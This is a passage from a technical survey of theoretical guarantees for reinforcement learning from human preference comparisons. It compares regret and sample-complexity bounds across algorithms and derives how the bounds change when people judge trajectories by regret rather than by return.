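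Zhan and colleagues compare the bound for their algorithm, REGIME, with the bound for Pacchiano and colleagues' LPbRL on tabular tasks. Leaving out factors of B, R and H, LPbRL needs (|𝒮|²|𝒜|d + κ²d²)/ε² judgements and REGIME needs κ²d²/ε². With 20 states, 4 actions and 5 features, LPbRL's bound is about 18 times as large as REGIME's at κ = 4.3. At κ = 150 it is only about 1% larger, because learning the weights then accounts for almost all of both bounds. The omitted factors may matter more than this difference. With the smallest permitted λ, REGIME's bound contains H⁵, which is 100,000 for a ten-step task.

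Zhan and colleagues' definition of κ also disagrees with their printed formula. They define κ over score differences up to r_max, the highest possible return. Under this definition, κ equals 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max), but the printed formula has 2r_max in the exponents. For r_max = 10, κ is 22,000 by the definition and 485 million by the formula. The larger value is safer because the learner's candidate rewards may assign negative returns, which widens the range of differences.

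REGIME doesn't solve LPbRL's computing problem. It still has to find the most uncertain pair of policies N times. Zhan and colleagues suggest using gradient ascent, which may miss that pair. However, their bound does not depend on the number of policies considered, so the search can be limited to a prepared list of policies, as with LPbRL.

### Running in polynomial time

The search is hard because uncertainty about a trajectory isn't the sum of the uncertainties at its steps. Suppose one step has a feature value of +1 and another has −1. Both rewards may be uncertain, but they cancel, so the return is certain. A planner that adds a separate bonus for each uncertain step would give this trajectory too large a bonus.

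PR-LSVI, the algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, replaces the bonus with random noise. It works in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. In each round, the learner fits reward weights to the comparisons so far and draws random weights around this estimate, with more spread in directions that the comparisons have covered poorly. The drawn weights give every action a definite reward, so the learner can plan backwards from the last step as usual. In the example, the noise in the two steps cancels, as it should.

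The learner adds similar noise to its estimates of future value. It runs the resulting policy alongside the previous round's policy, because two trajectories from the same policy would become more alike as the policy improved, and comparing them would teach the learner little. All steps take polynomial time if the link function is logistic and the number of actions is finite.

To decide whether to ask for a judgement, the learner draws pairs of weight vectors and computes how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in return. It asks only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is T^(−x), with x at most ½, then for fixed d, H and κ

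learner's regret is of order T^(1−x), and the number of judgements is of order T^(2x)

Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve how this trade-off between regret and the number of judgements depends on T. Over a million rounds, x = ½ gives regret of order 1,000 with a judgement in every round, while x = ¼ gives regret of order 32,000 with only of order 1,000 judgements.

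Someone who only wants a good policy at the end gains less from this trade than it seems. The average loss per round is T^(−x), so reaching an average loss of 0.01 takes T^(2x) = 10,000 judgements for every x. With x = ½ this also takes 10,000 rounds, while x = ¼ takes 100 million. A smaller x therefore saves judgements over a given number of rounds, but not for a given accuracy. (This calculation is not in the paper and ignores all factors except T.)

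The full regret bound, for a threshold q, is of order

q·T·√d + d³·H^(5/2)·γ·√T + d^(17/2)·H^(11/2)·γ³, with γ = √(κ + B²)

and the number of judgements is of order d⁴γ⁴/q². Here B bounds the length of the reward weights. The last term of the regret bound doesn't grow with T, but it is enormous. With 5 features, 10 steps and the smallest possible γ of 2, it exceeds the largest regret the learner could incur until about 110 billion rounds have passed. The authors expect that the dependence on d and H can be improved. For now, PR-LSVI shows that learning from trajectory comparisons is possible in polynomial time, but its bound gives no useful estimate of how much data a project needs.

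### Tasks that linear features don't describe

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* has a second algorithm, PbTS, for richer classes of rewards and transitions. Like Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm, it uses posterior sampling, but its bound holds for any finite number of rounds. The bound grows like √T if the learner asks for preferences often enough, and it depends on eluder dimensions. But it holds only on average over tasks drawn from a prior that the learner knows, so it doesn't guarantee performance on a particular task. PbTS also accepts trajectory scores that are not sums of rewards, but the authors know of no efficient way to plan for such scores, even in tabular tasks.

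An earlier algorithm, from *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), doesn't need a prior. It learns a model and plans optimistically, following the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It learns the preference probabilities directly from a class of functions. Its regret is at most of order √T times a polynomial in H and in the complexity of the transition and preference classes. But it has to optimise over the whole set of policies, and *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* classes it as intractable even for tabular tasks.

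At ICML 2026, Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, presented a √T bound for general function classes and a new algorithm, recursive trajectory-based preference Q-learning (RTPQ). They measure the difficulty of a task by its dual episodic eluder dimension. This is a version of the eluder dimension that takes into account both that people judge whole trajectories and that they only compare them. For linear MDPs it is of order dH, and the regret bound becomes

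d·H·√T · max( H^(3/2), κ )

Mao and colleagues write 1/κ here, apparently because their κ is the smallest slope of the link function and not one over it.

Because of the maximum, hard comparisons do not increase the bound until κ exceeds H^(3/2). For ten steps this threshold is about 32, which allows score differences of up to about 3.4. Below it, the leading term is dH^(5/2)√T, compared with d³H^(5/2)γ√T for PR-LSVI. With five features, the new bound is at least 50 times smaller, which corresponds to at least 2,500 times fewer rounds, provided that both papers scale rewards and features alike. Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. Their formula supports this only while κ is moderate, since the bound is about 700 times larger at κ = 22,000 than at κ = 32. They call RTPQ provably efficient, but in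 this literature the phrase often refers only to the number of episodes, not to computing time.

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for smooth tasks with continuous states and actions. The learner must know a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two state-action pairs are. The kernel defines a large class of functions whose values tend to be close at similar pairs, without requiring a finite list of features. The rewards and transition probabilities must belong to this class, and the score must be a sum of rewards.

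Like PR-LSVI, the PROSTO algorithm fits a reward function to comparisons of trajectories, adds random noise to it and plans backwards. However, PROSTO draws the noise as a whole random function from a Gaussian process. It uses an ordinary exploration bonus for the transitions, which the learner observes at every step. In every round, both policies start from the same state and people compare their trajectories.

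The difficulty is that these function classes are so rich that the usual confidence bounds can become useless. Pavlovic and colleagues counter this by penalising complicated reward estimates more strongly as data accumulate. For Matérn kernels, a common family with an adjustable smoothness ν, they prove that the regret after many rounds is of order

κ·H^(5/2)·T^(1−c), with c = (b − 1)² / ( 2b(b + 1) ) and b = 2ν/d + 1

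where d is now the number of dimensions of the state-action space. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss tends to zero, but it may do so very slowly. With ν = 5/2 and five dimensions, c is 1/12, and halving the average loss takes about 4,100 times as many comparisons. With two dimensions it takes about 33 times as many, and for very smooth functions the factor approaches the usual 4. Whether an algorithm can achieve the best possible rate remains an open question. The known route to it for numerical rewards divides the space into small regions, which doesn't work when a single answer covers a trajectory through many of them.

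### When some comparisons are nearly certain

Except for those that leave κ unspecified, all the finite-sample bounds given above for score comparisons contain κ, which grows exponentially with the range of scores. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this exponential growth for language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt.

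They argue that the growth comes partly from the choice of what to compare. Suppose the current answer scores 10 points above a poor reference answer, and the best possible answer scores 11 points above the reference. The reference then beats the current answer about once in 22,000 comparisons and the best answer about once in 60,000, so it takes many comparisons to tell which of the two is better. If people instead compare each with an answer as good as the current one, the best answer wins 73% of the time and the current one 50%. An algorithm that always draws its second answer from a weak reference model therefore does need many comparisons, and a better proof wouldn't change that.

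This agrees with the bandit results of Faury and colleagues and of Abeille and colleagues, where a large κ does little lasting harm if the learner soon plays good options. By the same reasoning, the preference-to-reward interface is at a disadvantage when people compare full trajectories, because its fixed reference comes from a random policy.

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, divides learning into intervals. In each interval, it compares answers from the policy being trained with answers from a fixed policy, the sampler. At the end of the interval, the trained policy becomes the next sampler, so the sampler keeps improving. SE-POPO also gives its exploration bonus to reward functions that predict a high probability of beating the sampler, whereas earlier methods gave it to those that predicted a high reward.

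A lemma shows why this helps. Let y* be the best answer to a prompt, y the learner's answer and y′ the sampler's answer. If the reward r of y is at most one point above that of y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ]

where R_max is the range of rewards. A small shortfall in win probability therefore guarantees a small loss in reward, and the conversion factor grows in proportion to R_max instead of exponentially. The reason is that y* beats y′ at least half the time, because no answer is better than y*. If y isn't far above y′ either, then a noticeable gap between y* and y must include part of the steep middle of the link function.

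The condition on y also explains the intervals. The lemma does not cover answers much better than the sampler's, so the sampler has to improve in steps of roughly one point, and the number of steps should grow with R_max. These arguments give a sample complexity polynomial in the reward range. Xie and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that the exponential dependence might be unavoidable.

SE-POPO is also practical, because its inner routine adds only one term to the objective of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO outperformed methods with and without active exploration on public benchmarks.

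The proof covers a single step, where an answer has a fixed reward, and it doesn't extend directly to partial return in random environments. In the lottery task, two policies that both take the gamble are equally good. But if one wins and the other loses, their returns differ by 21 points, and a better sampler wouldn't reduce that difference.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the comparisons already exist and no one can collect more. The reward function that best fits them may be badly wrong about behaviour the data don't contain, and a policy that maximises it may exploit these errors. Offline methods therefore plan pessimistically, judging each policy by the worst case the data allow.

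*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents an algorithm called Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP). MCP first fits a reward function and a transition model to the data by maximum likelihood, then alternates between two steps. The first step searches for a reward function and a transition model that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour in the dataset, with a penalty for departing from the fitted models where there are data. The second shifts the policy towards actions that do well even under these unfavourable models. MCP outputs a mixture of the policies from all iterations.

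Write π for the policy that the learner wants to match, such as the best one. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover π. For rewards, Wang and Zhou measure this by a coefficient C_R. It is the largest factor by which a wrong candidate reward can have a greater average error on comparisons between trajectories of π and the reference behaviour than on comparisons in the data. C_P is the corresponding factor for transitions. After enough iterations, MCP comes within R_max·ε of the value of π once the number of labelled pairs is of order

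κ²·C_R²/ε² + H²·(C_P + M)²/ε²

multiplied by terms for the size of the two model classes. The score can be any function of the trajectory in a known class, with values between 0 and R_max.

C_R can be very large when the reward class is unrestricted. Suppose the dataset comes from a policy that chooses at random between two actions for ten steps, and π always takes the same action in the same state. Each of π's trajectories is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely under π as in the data. C_R can be as large as this ratio, which would multiply the required data by about a million. For the same dataset, C_R may be close to 1 if a few features determine the reward and all of them vary in the data.

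The remaining factor, M, measures coverage for the policies that MCP tries along the way, not for π. These include its starting policy, which picks actions uniformly at random. If the dataset consists of careful demonstrations, it may cover π well and random behaviour hardly at all, and M could be huge. The guarantee therefore depends on more than the data covering one good policy, which is all that Wang and Zhou present it as requiring. The paper doesn't make this point, but it follows from the definition of M. The theorem also sets the strengths of the two penalties according to C_R, C_P and M, which a user can't compute without knowing the true reward and transitions.

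Wang and Zhou also compare MCP with earlier offline methods. A method by Zhu and colleagues handles only linear rewards. Two methods for general classes, FREEHAND and Sim-OPRL, optimise over explicit sets of plausible models, which is intractable. A third, APPO, can be implemented but assumes either known transitions or a class that contains the right value functions, and its bound grows as 1/ε⁴. MCP replaces the explicit sets with penalties that standard training methods can handle. However, the proof assumes that training finds the worst-case model, which may not happen with neural networks.

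An offline dataset can also be a starting point for further learning. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* studies how to identify the best policy partly from an existing set of comparisons, which may be biased or come from different situations. The goal is a good final policy, so losses during learning don't count.

### The methods side by side

In the table, "sum" means that the method needs a score that adds up rewards over the steps, and "class" means that it accepts any trajectory score in a class the learner knows. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and d is the number of features or the eluder dimension. The bounds omit logarithms, constants and some bounds on the size of features and weights.

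| Method | Feedback | Score | Task structure | Bound | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | Trajectory comparisons | Class: linear in known features | Known transitions, or tabular | Learner's regret κd√T, plus transition terms if unknown | Search over all policies |
| Kong and Yang's algorithm | Labels on single actions | Sum of 0–1 rewards | Tabular, or linear with non-negative features | H·d²/Δ² labels | Practical for linear classes |
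| Novoseller and colleagues' posterior sampling | Trajectory comparisons | Class: linear in trajectory features | Tabular | Asymptotic only | Practical |
| Xu and colleagues' algorithm | Trajectory comparisons | Neither: strong stochastic transitivity | Tabular | Finite number of episodes | Practical |
| Interface with UCBVI-BF | Single-action comparisons | Sum | Tabular | κ²H²S²A²/ε² judgements | Polynomial time |
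| P-OMLE | Trajectory comparisons | Class | Low generalised eluder dimension | κ²H²d/ε² judgements, plus transition terms | Joint search over policies and models |
| REGIME | Trajectory comparisons in one batch | Sum, linear in features | Any with a reward-free model learner | κ²H⁵d²/ε² judgements | Search over pairs of policies |
| PR-LSVI | Trajectory comparisons, asked selectively | Sum | Linear MDP | Learner's regret T^(1−x) with T^(2x) judgements | Polynomial time |
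| PbTS | Trajectory comparisons, asked selectively | Class, but planning is practical only for a sum | Small eluder dimension, known prior | √T on average over the prior | Needs posterior sampling |
| Optimistic planning (2022) | Trajectory comparisons | Class of preference functions | Small eluder dimension | √T times a polynomial in d and H | Intractable |
| RTPQ | Trajectory comparisons | Probably sum, given its use of Q-functions | General classes; bound shown for linear MDPs | dH√T·max(H^(3/2), κ) | No running time in the abstract |
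| PROSTO | Trajectory comparisons | Sum | Smooth rewards and transitions, known kernel | κH^(5/2)T^(1−c), with c below ½ | Polynomial time |
| SE-POPO | Comparisons of answers to a prompt | Class: one score per answer | Single step | Polynomial in the reward range | Practical, extends DPO |
| MCP | Fixed set of trajectory comparisons | Class | Data cover a good policy and those tried on the way | κ²C_R²/ε² + H²(C_P + M)²/ε² labelled pairs | Practical, but without a guarantee for neural networks |

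## Redoing the analysis for full episodes judged by regret

Most of the guarantees discussed so far assume that people score an episode by its return. The same proofs can still apply if people score it by negated segment regret, because the regret model for a reward r is the partial-return model for a different reward, A*. This requires two conditions. First, a policy that loses little when A* counts as the reward must also lose little of the true reward, which always holds because the two losses are equal. Second, the functions the algorithm can learn must include A*. Depending on the task, including it can take no extra effort, be difficult, or be impractical.

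The identities below come from published papers. Their consequences for the guarantees and the related calculations are derived here and are not published theorems, unless a source is cited.

### Splitting the return into skill and luck

Take one step of an episode, in which the learner chooses action a_h in state s_h, receives r_h and moves to s_{h+1}. This step's contribution to the luck term is, as before,

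luck_h = r_h + V*(s_{h+1}) − Q*(s_h,a_h)

Adding the optimal advantage, Q*(s_h,a_h) − V*(s_h), removes Q*:

A*(s_h,a_h) + luck_h = r_h + V*(s_{h+1}) − V*(s_h)

Now sum this over the whole episode. Each intermediate value of V* appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and V* is zero after the last step. What remains is

return = V*(start) + sum of A* + luck term

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove a discounted version of this identity for the value function of any policy, not only an optimal one. They call the advantages the skill part of the return. The lottery task with a prize of 11 shows the split between skill and luck.

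| Trajectory | Return | V*(start) | Sum of A* | Luck term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| won | 11 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| lost | −10 | 0.5 | 0 | −10.5 |
| safe | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Segment regret depends only on the sum of A* over the segment, so luck and a favourable starting state don't affect the answers of someone who judges by regret.

### Why the lost reward is the same

Given everything that has happened up to and including the choice of a_h, the average of r_h + V*(s_{h+1}) is Q*(s_h,a_h) by definition. The luck in each step therefore averages zero, whatever policy the learner follows and even if that policy depends on the history. Averaging the identity over the trajectories of a policy π gives

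V^π(start) − V*(start) = average over π's trajectories of the sum of A*

This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Pan and Schölkopf derive it in the same way, directly from their identity. In the lottery, a policy that gambles 30% of the time has a value of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Its average sum of A* is 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35, which equals 0.15 − 0.5.

So if A* counts as the reward, optimal policies have an expected score of 0, the highest possible, and every other policy falls short by exactly the true reward it loses. A guarantee concerns policies that are only nearly optimal, so proving it requires the size of this loss, not only the fact that r and A* have the same optimal policies. If start states are random, we average both sides over them, and the average of V*(start) is the same for every policy.

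The learner's regret is a sum of such losses, so it is also the same whether computed from r or from A*. Theorem 1 of Pacchiano and colleagues therefore holds unchanged for people who judge by segment regret, provided that the sum of A* along a trajectory is linear in bounded features that the learner can compute beforehand. The proof does not require the score to be a return. If people's answers follow the regret model with every score difference multiplied by a factor β, the theorem bounds β times the lost reward, and dividing by β gives the bound in reward units.

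The same substitution works for bounds on sample complexity and for offline methods. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a bound for preferences based on cumulative return. In its proof, errors in the learned reward matter only through the difference between two averages, one over the trajectories of the policy to be matched and one over the dataset. Replacing r with A* preserves the form of this argument and lowers every policy's value by the same amount. The bound then covers preferences based on regret if the reward class includes A* and the constants allow for the range of A*.

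### One weight for each step, state and action

In a tabular task, the learner can always represent A* exactly by using one indicator feature for each combination of step, state and action. The unknown weights are then the values of A*. Indicators for state-action pairs alone are not enough, even if the reward function is the same at every step, because A* depends on how many steps remain. For example, a wrong turn that lowers the best achievable return by three units early in the episode may not lower it at all on the last step.

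With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, a stationary reward has 40 weights and A* has 200. The number of rounds that Theorem 1 requires grows with d²/ε², so this fivefold increase in d raises it 25-fold if everything else stays equal.

This factor applies to learning from the judgements. When the learner also has to estimate the transitions, Theorem 2 of Pacchiano and colleagues adds two terms that grow only like √d. At κ = 4.3, those terms make up most of the bound for this task, and the required number of rounds rises about sixfold. The increase disappears if the analysis already allowed a different reward at each step. REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, fits separate weights for every step, so its number of parameters stays the same when A* replaces r.

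If the reward depends only on the state and action, both r and A* are linear in the 200 indicators. The guarantee then covers the same run of the algorithm whichever of the two models people follow, as long as W and κ are large enough for both. A project that can't tell which model people follow could accept the extra weights instead of guessing.

### When the reward has only a few features

Researchers often assume that the reward is linear in a few features, such as the six map features of the delivery task. Even then, A* is generally not linear in those features, because V* contains a maximum over actions.

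Suppose chance sends a delivery robot either into an empty corridor or to a junction with a parcel. At the junction, the robot can pick up the parcel for a reward of w or drive past it. Driving past and the corridor both give 0. The reward has a single unknown weight, w, which is negative if the parcel isn't worth carrying. Driving past has an optimal advantage of −max(w, 0), so a person who judges by segment regret prefers the corridor to driving past with probability σ(max(w, 0)), which is 0.73 for w = 1. Both trajectories have a return of 0, so a learner that assumes partial return predicts an even split for every w.

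The failure also biases the estimate of w. Suppose w = 1 and people compare each pair of the three trajectories equally often. They prefer picking the parcel up to driving past it with probability 0.73, but they are indifferent between picking it up and the corridor, since neither involves a mistake. The partial-return learner must fit both results with the same weight, so its estimate is about 0.47 even with unlimited data. The sign is right, so the robot still picks up the parcel. But because the estimate is about half the true value, a planner that has to weigh the parcel against something else can make the wrong choice.

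In the extreme case, the reward's features can't represent any of the preferences. If the reward is an unknown constant −c per step, all equally long segments have the same partial return. But in the grid world of Knox and colleagues, the two equally long segments have regrets of 0 and 4, and no choice of c reproduces the resulting preference. Complete episodes that reach the goal after different numbers of steps avoid this problem because their total rewards differ.

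The structure of a linear MDP doesn't solve it either. It makes Q* linear in the known features, but the sum of A* along a trajectory also contains −V* for every state visited, and V* remains a maximum. The guarantee for PR-LSVI therefore doesn't cover regret preferences with the original features. (V* would cancel if both options began in the same state and lasted one step.)

### Adding the values of states as unknown weights

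A learner that knows the transitions can keep the reward's features and add a few more. Rearranging the identity gives

sum of A* = return − V*(start) − luck term

The return is linear in the reward's features. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the luck in a step is V*(s_{h+1}) minus its average over the possible next states. These values of V* are unknown, but the transition probabilities are known, so the learner can treat each value as one more weight to estimate. The feature for each value is 1 if that state came next and 0 otherwise, minus the probability that it would come next. These features are all bounded, and the learner can compute them before anyone answers a question.

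For the task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, this requires 40 weights for the reward and 40 for the values of states at steps 2 to 5. If all episodes start in the same state, V*(start) cancels in every comparison. The total is 80 weights instead of 200, and the number of rounds grows 4-fold instead of 25-fold. Fitting V* separately, even though it follows from the reward, requires some extra data but keeps the score linear and avoids planning during fitting.

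Only transitions with a random outcome need the extra weights. Suppose the reward has six features and the robot can slip in just one cell, from which it lands in one of two others. There are then six weights for the reward and two extra weights for each of the first four steps, or 14 in total.

In a deterministic task, the luck term is zero. If both trajectories are complete episodes from the same start state, the regret and partial return models give the same probabilities, so the regret model needs no extra weights or data. If the start states differ, the learner adds one weight per start state for V*(start).

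*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a provably sample-efficient method that explores while learning from preferences, and interprets DPO as implicitly approximating Q*. Its theory covers deterministic tasks in which each episode begins with a prompt, which is the usual setting in theory for language models. It leaves other reinforcement learning settings to future work. The difference in return between two complete answers to the same prompt equals the difference in their negated segment regret, so the paper's guarantee also holds when people judge complete answers by regret. The paper provides no evidence about tasks with random transitions.

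### Searching over rewards

In a task with thousands of states, one weight per state and step is too many. The learner could instead search over reward functions. For each candidate r, it computes A* by planning, adds up A* along each trajectory, and checks how well these sums predict the answers. The number of parameters then equals the number of reward features, regardless of how many states there are.

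This barely increases the covering number. If two rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, the returns of a trajectory differ by at most Hε. Q* and V* each differ by at most ε for each remaining step, so A* differs by at most twice that amount. Summed over the episode, the difference in A* is at most H(H+1)ε. A cover for the regret scores therefore needs a grid of rewards that is H + 1 times finer. For 5 steps, this adds about 1.8 per parameter to the logarithm of the covering number.

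Regret causes more trouble for other parts of the analysis, including optimisation. Under partial return with linear features, the log-likelihood is concave, so any standard optimiser finds its maximum. Under regret, it can have flat regions away from the maximum. In the parcel example, suppose 73 of 100 people prefer the corridor to driving past. The best fit is w ≈ 1, but the likelihood is flat for all negative w, because driving past is optimal when the parcel is worthless. An optimiser that starts at w = −1 has no gradient to follow and stays there. A guarantee for the best-fitting reward doesn't cover the reward this optimiser returns.

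The learner also needs the transitions to compute A*. It could search over all plausible transition models together with the rewards, but this can take more parameters than listing the A* values directly. With 10 states and 4 actions, the transitions have 360 free probabilities, so the combined search has 400 parameters, twice as many as the list. If the learner instead estimates the transitions first and plans with the estimate, every candidate A* contains some error. Realizability then holds only approximately, but the proofs assume it holds exactly.

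The eluder dimension is a further concern. Suppose the junction can hold any of a huge variety of parcels, each described by a vector x of d properties, with a reward of ⟨θ,x⟩ + b. Driving past parcel x then has an optimal advantage of

−max(0, ⟨θ,x⟩ + b)

Except for the sign, this is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function common in neural networks that equals its input when positive and zero otherwise. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* proves that the class of all such functions, with x in a ball of radius 1 and ‖θ‖² + b² at most R², has an eluder dimension of at least

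(R / 4ε)^(d/2)

for every ε below R/4. The theorem is about ReLU functions and doesn't mention preferences, but the parcel task contains this class, so the bound applies to its optimal advantages too. With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.025, the dimension is at least 100,000. The rewards themselves are linear in 11 features, and their eluder dimension is of order 11 times a logarithm.

This happens because the ReLU is flat over much of its range. For each of many parcels, some choice of θ and b makes only that parcel worth picking up, so we learn nothing about it from finding out that driving past the others was no mistake. The upper bounds on the eluder dimension for models with a link function avoid this problem by assuming that the link's slope never falls to zero.

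A large eluder dimension makes the bound for P-OMLE useless here, and the bound for the preference-to-reward interface is even worse because it grows with the cube of this dimension. But a large eluder dimension doesn't prove that the task is hard to learn. If the robot picks up a bad parcel, its segment regret is the entire negative reward of that parcel, which is linear in x. Comparing pickups of 11 suitably chosen bad parcels with the corridor, each often enough to average out the noise, would therefore reveal θ and b. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* cites several works in which guarantees based on the dimension are too loose. The problem is also limited to tasks with many states. In a small table, the optimal advantages belong to a linear class with 80 or 200 weights, so their eluder dimension can't exceed that of the linear class.

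### What happens to κ

The regret model can raise or lower the largest possible score difference, and therefore κ. In the lottery, where the extreme returns come from luck, the difference falls from 21 to 0.5 and κ falls from more than a billion to 4.3.

More generally, if no single decision lowers the best achievable expected return by more than c, the sum of A* over an episode lies between −cH and 0. This range is small in tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, even if returns vary widely. Zhan and colleagues use a similar fact for comparisons of single actions, where their sample complexity depends on a bound on the advantages that can be much smaller than the highest possible return of a trajectory.

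In the worst case, however, segment regret has a wider range than return. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and H. A decision at the first step can lose up to H, one at the second step up to H − 1, and so on. If one trajectory could include all these losses, its segment regret would be H(H+1)/2, or roughly H²/2.

In a deterministic task this is impossible, because once a learner has lost all future reward, its later actions add no regret. With random transitions, a learner can make a mistake, keep its future reward by luck, and then risk it again. Suppose a careful action always gives a reward of 1, while a reckless one gives 0 and ends all further reward with probability 0.99. A learner that acts recklessly at all ten steps and is lucky each time has a segment regret of about 54.6, although its return is only 10 below the best possible. People who judge by regret would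 count the expected loss from each reckless action, even when that loss did not happen.

The chance of surviving all nine transitions is 10⁻¹⁸, so this trajectory will almost never occur. But κ covers everything the prior bounds allow, and a difference of 54.6 makes κ about 5 × 10²³, compared with 22,000 for a difference of 10.

The table gives the number of rounds relative to partial return with 40 weights, for the task with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and counts only the factor κ²d², which combines κ with the number of weights. The column with 80 weights applies only if the transitions are known.

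| Preferences | Largest score difference | κ | Rounds with 80 weights | Rounds with 200 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, no decision costs more than 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1/310 | 1/50 |
| Regret, no decision costs more than 1 | 5 | 150 | 4 | 25 |
| Regret, no limit known | 15 | 3.3 million | 1.9 billion | 12 billion |

A good bound on the return lost by a single decision can thus matter far more than the number of weights. The learner needs this bound before it starts, and someone has to justify it without knowing the reward.

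The learner also has to use the bound correctly. In Theorem 1, κ depends on W and B, the limits on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. With 200 indicators, these limits allow score differences of about 210 in the last row of the table, although the true maximum is 15. The learner can avoid this by limiting each A* value, instead of the weight vector's length, when it projects its estimate. The proof step involving κ only needs the permitted weights to form a convex set that contains the true weights.

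Another property of regret preferences could eventually lead to better bounds. Segment regret is never negative, and its average for a policy is the reward the policy loses. If a policy loses 0.1 on average, then by Markov's inequality at most 10% of its trajectories have segment regret above 1. Most of the learner's comparisons therefore become nearly even as it improves, and nearly even comparisons give the most informative answers.

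This removes an obstacle to extending SE-POPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, to random environments. Trajectories from two optimal policies can still have different returns by chance, but they always tie under the regret model. For a single step, SE-POPO's bound is of order d·R_max⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Whether a similar bound holds for full episodes judged by regret is an open question.

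### If people judge the policy instead of the action

Everything above relies on A*, which scores each action assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that regret should reflect what the agent's own policy π achieves. They score each step by Q^π(s,a) − V*(s) and label every segment with the policy that produced it. They argue that without these labels, a learner can mistake the effects of a bad policy for randomness in the environment.

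This definition changes the analysis. Leaving out the discounting and the entropy bonus that Cho and colleagues use, consider a policy that acts optimally except for a mistake at step 5 that costs 1. Q^π already includes this loss at steps 1 to 4, so the mistake counts five times in the total. A mistake at step 1 that costs the same counts once. On average, a policy's total score is therefore

1 × (average A* at step 1) + 2 × (average A* at step 2) + … + H × (average A* at step H)

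The performance difference lemma no longer gives an equality, but since A* is never positive, the loss in score is between 1 and H times the lost reward. Optimal policies still have the highest score, and a bound on the learner's regret in score units also bounds the lost reward, though possibly loosely.

The harder problem is that two identical trajectories can now have different scores if different policies produced them. Theorem 1 assumes that the score depends only on the trajectory, so it doesn't apply as stated. A learner that runs the policies itself knows which policy produced each trajectory and could include this in the features, but a learner given a dataset without policy labels can't.

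### What researchers have proved for the regret model

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) proves that its method recovers the optimal policy from an unbounded number of preferences when people judge by regret. The method learns a policy directly, using a definition of A* from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. Under this definition, the values e^(A*(s,a)) add up to 1 over the actions in each state, so A* is the logarithm of the optimal policy's probabilities. Like the identifiability theorem, the result does not give the number of judgements needed to reach a tolerance ε.

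Four searches of arXiv found no finite-sample bound for full episodes judged by segment regret. The searches didn't cover journals or the wider web, so such a bound may exist. The guarantees derived above fill part of this gap, but no one has reviewed them as theorems.

The closest published setting is in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies comparisons of two actions in the same state. It assumes that the probability of preferring one action depends on the difference between their optimal advantages. The learner chooses from a general class of advantage functions, and the paper measures the size of this class by its bracketing number, which is closely related to the covering number.

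## Single actions and short segments judged by regret

A person can also judge by regret without seeing a full episode. They can compare two actions in one state, call a single action good or bad, or compare clips of a few steps. The guarantees for full episodes don't automatically carry over to any of these judgments.

### Two actions in the same state

When someone compares actions a and a′ in the same state s, V*(s) is part of both optimal advantages and cancels:

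A*(s,a) − A*(s,a′) = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a′)

Comparing two actions in the same state removes the maximum in V*, the main obstacle to learning from full episodes judged by regret. In a linear MDP, the difference in the actions' scores is then linear in the difference between their feature vectors. The learner can fit it by ordinary logistic regression, without extra weights for state values.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this feedback for a fixed dataset. The states come from one distribution, and another distribution generates two actions for each state. They assume that Q*(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ*⟩, where the feature vectors have length at most L and θ* has length at most B. Write Σ for the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons, where x is the feature difference in a comparison. For any λ > 0, the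 maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB² )

where C is a constant and the length on the left is weighted by Σ + λI. The lemma computes κ for score differences up to LB, but two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L. Another theorem in the same paper, for rankings split into pairs, uses 2LB, which is the safer choice. For LB = 5 it raises κ from 150 to 22,000.

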